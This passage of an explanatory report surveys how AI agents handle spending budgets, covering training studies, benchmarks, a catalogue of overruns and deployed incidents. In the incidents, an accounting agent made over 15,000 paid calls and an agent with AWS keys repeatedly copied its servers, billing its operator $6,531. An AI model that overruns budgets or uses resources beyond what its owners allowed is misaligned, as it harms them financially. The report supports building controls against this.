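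The untrained models did poorly even though they had the same budget information. With 36 steps, the larger model solved 37 per cent of the AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller solved 19 per cent. Under token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of runs. Training with a reward for success alone improved the results, but compliance remained weak. The stronger budget-dependent rewards improved both success within budget and compliance.

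Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also combined more app calls into each step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps, compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained only to succeed made around one call per step whatever their budget. Every agent's instructions included the advice that combining calls would save steps, so training with these three methods made agents follow it more often.

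The improvements extended to budgets the agents had not seen in training. The larger model trained with budgets of 10 to 29 steps, and the team tested it with budgets of 4 to 36. The stronger methods also kept their advantage on harder AppWorld tasks with new apps. They kept it without retraining on ASTRA, a different set of personal-assistant tasks with the same Python interface, which probably made the transfer easier.

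To measure compliance without enforcement, Lamb and colleagues let agents continue after using up their budgets. No method kept every run within budget in all the tests. Gate-Neg generally came closest, but its agents solved fewer tasks than those trained with Gate, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit. The team concludes that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff.

The ranking of the rewards is uncertain because the team trained most agents only once. When it trained Linear-Mag three times in one setting, the results at intermediate budgets differed by about ten points. The 0.4-point gap between Dual and Gate is therefore too small to show that one is better.

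Another training method, from *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), shows a search agent how many searches remain only during the first phase of training. Afterwards the agent sees only the total budget and has to work out how many searches are left from its own record of the run.

### Three different interventions

The results of the placebo trial and the training study are compatible if a model has to learn how to use budget information before it helps. In the placebo trial, telling an agent its budget gave no benefit. In the training study, agents adapted to the budgets they read, but untrained models performed poorly even when they could see their budget.

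*BAGEN* assumed that an outside program would read the agent's prediction and stop the run, so the savings didn't depend on any change in the agent's behaviour. An agent can therefore ignore its remaining budget when choosing actions and still give a useful warning when asked.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Nabi and colleagues compared success rates under the same enforced cap, so wasting fewer tokens would raise an agent's score only if the agent also solved more tasks. Lamb and colleagues switched the cap off and measured compliance directly. A budget sentence could in principle make agents more compliant without helping them solve more tasks under a cap.

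### Tests on more capable models

Several experiments from July to October 2026 gave budgets to larger models, but none included a placebo. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the budget instead. Its agents answered questions with tools priced from 18 units for a simple search to 260 for a "deep research" tool.

On 115 questions that required the expensive tool, a successful run used about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used the tool with a budget of 202 units, used it once with 370 units, and used it three times with 644 units. On 72 easy questions, for which a simple search was enough, Gemini 2.5 Pro wastefully used the expensive tool more often when its budget was larger, in 1.4 per cent of runs with 90 units and 19.4 per cent with 480 units.

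In the main test, Claude Sonnet exceeded its budget on 74 per cent of the easy questions and Gemini on 99 per cent. GPT-5.4 spent much less, but largely because it stopped early or answered from memory, which Wu and colleagues call budget compliance rather than budget conditioning.

An agent may also have to divide one budget among several tasks. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models six problems at a time, with a shared budget of either 20 or 80 per cent of what each model normally used. When the models worked with tools, they could see their remaining budget, and a program blocked further actions that drew on it once it ran out.

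The team compared the results with the best division of the budget, based on how often each model had solved each problem alone at different levels of spending. Finding that division is a knapsack problem, like the choice of purchases described earlier. The best division would have led to more solved problems in 71 of 72 comparisons and the same number in the other. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent facing new problems cannot know in advance which ones it will solve.

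Under the tight budget, models most often failed on problems they could have solved, because they had spent the budget on others. Under the looser budget, they more often stopped after partial progress.

Models can also ration a budget in one setting and waste it in another. Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, gave agents a sequence of 60 items of eight kinds, three of which were common. An agent could claim three kinds in total, and it earned a point whenever a kind it had claimed appeared. The best approach was to wait until a kind had appeared more than once. In one version the items were coloured balls. In others they were mathematical problems, and claiming a kind meant writing a program to solve it. The table shows how often the agents made their claims at first sight:

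| Model | Coloured balls | Must write a program, but it need not work | Must write a working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 39% | 100% |

The test allowed only three claims, so these agents couldn't exceed their budget, but they wasted it by making claims too early. Training didn't fully fix this. After practising with the balls, a smaller model reduced its first-sight claims from 74 to 6 per cent, and the habit carried over to coins and arrows but not to writing programs.

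In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to package their abilities in a cheaper, reusable form. The cap ended 21 of 60 runs before the agents finished. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs with the same stated budget but no cutoff, some agents produced substantially better work.

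## Records from deployed systems

Reports from deployed systems show how budget overruns start, what harm they cause and who notices them. They are much less useful for estimating how common overruns are, because people report the runs that went wrong and seldom count the ones that didn't.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Besides testing budget software, Khan catalogued 63 confirmed overruns by language-model agents from 2023 to 2026. The overruns come from 21 open-source projects, mostly frameworks that programmers use to build agents.

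Khan began with projects that had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A project qualified if it offered a budget setting or if somebody had already reported runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' public issue reports for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit", and kept 110 of 167 candidates:

- 63 reports of overruns from users
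- 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken
- 14 requests for a budget control, with no overrun attached
- 5 borderline cases

Most of the losses were small, and the largest was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days when the agent got stuck in a loop while condensing its conversation history.

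To check the coding, a second person labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. The four labels were fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Khan reports *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (p − q)/(1 − q)

Here p is the share of ratings on which the raters agreed, and q is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each label. With q at about 0.35, κ is 0.837, which is high. The raters had most trouble separating feature requests from unfixed bugs, because a question like "Can we control X?" could be either.

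This score doesn't validate the number 63. The two bug labels cover 82 of the 110 entries, and the second rater did not score the separate step in which Khan sorted the entries into confirmed overruns, acknowledged gaps and other categories.

Khan also grouped all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying | 27 | 12 |
| The system hides or misreports costs | 22 | 9 |
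| The text sent with each call keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data multiplies costs | 13 | 5 |
| The framework has no overall budget | 12 | 6 |
| Sub-agents multiply calls or share a budget unsafely | 11 | 6 |
| The framework silently drops the user's settings | 6 | 3 |
| Images or other media inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

Agreement was much lower here, with a κ of 0.44. The raters agreed reliably only on which entries were about cost reporting (0.78) and images and other media (0.65). Retrying is probably a common cause, but the exact counts are unreliable.

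A limit on the number of steps would end a retry loop, but it would not prevent another of Khan's examples, in which a component that observed an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in one call. A cap on total spending covers both, whatever causes the overspending, but only if the monitor's cost figures are right. The 22 entries about hidden or misreported costs are therefore the hardest for a budget monitor to handle.

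Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of the report. Khan found no case of someone preventing an overrun before any user had paid for it, but a prevented overrun would rarely lead to an issue report.

The catalogue gives no estimate of how often overruns occur, because Khan chose the projects partly for their signs of the problem and nobody knows the total number of runs among which the 63 overruns occurred. The catalogue also leaves out closed commercial platforms and reports in languages other than English. The number of entries rises from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but agent use also grew over those years, so Khan doesn't treat the rise as evidence that overruns became more likely.

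As a partial check on the selection, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for words about cost, read 186 of their 3,461 issues, and found relevant reports in 12 of the projects (60 per cent). So the problem isn't confined to the projects in the original search. But the figure counts projects with at least one such report and doesn't measure how many users or runs overspend. A single rater also did the whole check and, in more than half of the relevant cases, looked at little beyond the title and first comment.

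### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business, describes a far more expensive failure. Churchill (2026) retells the case from press coverage in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed financial company had deployed an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, and ran up about $50,000 in charges. The failure, which involved no attacker, also disrupted live transactions.

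The average call cost about 3.30 dollars, so a cap of 5 dollars per call might have blocked very little. A limit of 60 calls per minute would have slowed the agent, but it could still have spent about 12,000 dollars in an hour. A total budget of 1,000 dollars would have stopped it after roughly 300 calls, or little more than a minute at its average speed.

Churchill recommends a budget and a rate cap that a program checks before each paid action, and a rule that the agent must stop and call in a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. The stopping rule might have ended this run after a handful of calls. Neither the limits nor the stopping rule would have fully protected the ledger, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases and do a lot of damage in three hundred calls. Churchill therefore also argues that the agent should only have been able to propose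 corrections.

### A cloud bill of 6,531 dollars

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), written by a bystander, is the fullest public account of an overrun. It describes an agent that asked on 9 May 2026 to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running Internet infrastructure. The agent's operator wanted an index of the network and had given it a key to an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider.

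According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five servers with 48 processors each, and supporting services. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole system each time. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

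The agent may not have caused the whole bill by itself. Lan Tian also reports that people on the network fed the agent misleading information and tried to make it waste outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for.

Each request to apply the template looked like the one before, so a monitor that checked requests one at a time would have had no more basis for blocking the fifth copy than the first, unless it also checked which servers were already running.

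InfoQ describes a second case, in which attackers stole a three-person agency's AWS access keys and used 14,000 dollars' worth of language-model calls in one day. The agency normally paid AWS 10 to 15 dollars a month. It had been experimenting with a chatbot that it expected to cost less than 100 dollars, but its keys gave access to every model on the service. Only a limit on the account or the keys could have stopped the attackers, because their calls bypassed the chatbot's code and would have bypassed any budget counter in it.

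### Knight Capital

Automated trading had a much larger overrun years before language-model agents existed. Knight Capital was a major American stockbroker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In October 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, issued an order describing what went wrong at Knight on 1 August 2012.

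The fault involved a counter that kept a running total of the shares traded for each customer's order. An old feature of the software used this counter to stop trading when the order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program without testing whether the old feature still worked.

In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old feature. When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore started running the old code, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

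In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over 460 million dollars, or around 10 million a minute. Its staff made things worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too.

Knight had a 2 million dollar limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight's main risk tool displayed positions only after the trades, and it relied on people to watch the screen. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

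The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010. Its market-access rule requires brokers to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer's combined orders and for the firm's, and to reject any order that would exceed them. Brokers must also reject orders that break limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule thus combines a cumulative limit with per-step caps and something close to a rate limit. The SEC said brokers should measure exposure by orders entered rather than trades completed, which serves the same purpose as reserving money before a paid call.

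A capital threshold works more like a balance limit than a spending budget, since a broker can reduce its exposure by closing positions.

The rule had required a check on every order for about a year when Knight's software failed, but Knight still had no check that worked. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined the firm 12 million dollars, in the agency's first case under the rule.

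### Alerts, delayed actions and caps

Cloud and AI companies offer several controls that customers may think of as budgets. Some only send a message, while others stop the service. By late 2026 the main ones included:

| Provider | Control | What happens at the limit | Delay or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Budgets | An alert, or an automatic action such as restricting the account | Works from billing data up to 24 hours old |
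| AWS | Monthly spend limit for a project | AWS pauses the project for the rest of the month | Available to a limited number of customers |
| Google Cloud | Spend Caps | A monthly financial cap takes effect | Covers only the chosen services within a project |
| Anthropic | Monthly cap for each customer tier | The service refuses further calls | Starts afresh on the first of the month |
| OpenAI | Maximum answer length | The answer ends | Applies to each call, not to the total |

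Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, dates Google's Spend Caps to July 2026 and the AWS spend limit to September 2026. When the DN42 agent was running in May, its operator could have set up AWS Budgets, but not the new spend limit.

A 24-hour delay in billing data matters little when a forgotten server costs 10 dollars a day. At the accounting agent's rate of 50,000 dollars an hour, spending could reach 1.2 million dollars before the first hour's charges were certain to appear. InfoQ points out that an automatic budget action has the same weakness as an alert, because it also relies on the delayed figures. In the stolen-key case, the attackers could have spent the full 14,000 dollars before such an action took effect.

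Khan takes a more favourable view of automatic budget actions on Bedrock, the AWS service from which the attackers bought their model calls, and rates them above any counter in the customer's own code because the provider itself withdraws access. Both assessments can be right, because a faulty or malicious program can bypass a counter but not the provider's control, while a counter can block the next call immediately.

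Pausing a service may not stop the charges immediately either. Tech & Business reports a claim by a user in Japan that their bill for Google's Gemini models rose from $44,000 to $128,000 after they paused access. The claim is unconfirmed, and either late billing for earlier calls or continued use could explain the increase.

AWS's billing data can lag by up to a day, but its activity log records server launches and model calls within minutes. InfoQ therefore advises customers to set alerts on those events instead of on spending. It also recommends blocking expensive types of server and giving each agent its own account. These measures would have helped the operator of the DN42 agent, but InfoQ overstates their effect when it claims they would have turned both incidents into blocked requests. A ban on large servers is only a per-step cap, so an agent that kept duplicating its system could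 still run up a large bill on small servers. OpenAI's limit on answer length likewise caps each answer but not the total.

### Should a hard cap be the default?

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, argues that every service that charges by use should have a hard spending cap by default, because agents now make it easy for people to start paid services they don't fully understand. An email alert doesn't stop the spending if the customer is asleep when it arrives. He would let customers remove the cap by ticking a prominent box that says they accept responsibility for further charges.

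The main objection is that a cap can shut down something people depend on. An online shop might reach its limit because of a successful sale and lose customers at its busiest moment. Under AWS's new spend limit, a project that hits its limit on the 5th of the month stays paused for more than three weeks unless somebody intervenes. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, though this is an expectation and he gives no data. It seems likely for hobbyists and small firms, but is less obviously true of a large company for which $10,000 is a minor expense.

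A cap reduces how much money the owner can lose, but it also gives outsiders a way to take the service offline. The people who tried to waste the DN42 agent's traffic could have done the same to any public chatbot with a fixed budget, using up the budget until the chatbot stopped answering everyone.

The default matters most for people who never look at the settings. A company that runs a critical service is more likely to have staff who will find the setting and turn off the cap than the three-person agency, which had left its keys with access to every model. This favours Willison's default for new accounts. Turning the cap on for existing customers would be riskier, because some have built services on the assumption that nothing will cut them off.

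The market-access rule is stricter than Willison's proposal because a broker can choose its thresholds but can't opt out of setting them. The difference is reasonable if the limit protects other people. A customer who removes a cloud spending cap mostly risks their own money, while a broker that sends millions of mistaken orders moves prices for everyone trading those stocks.
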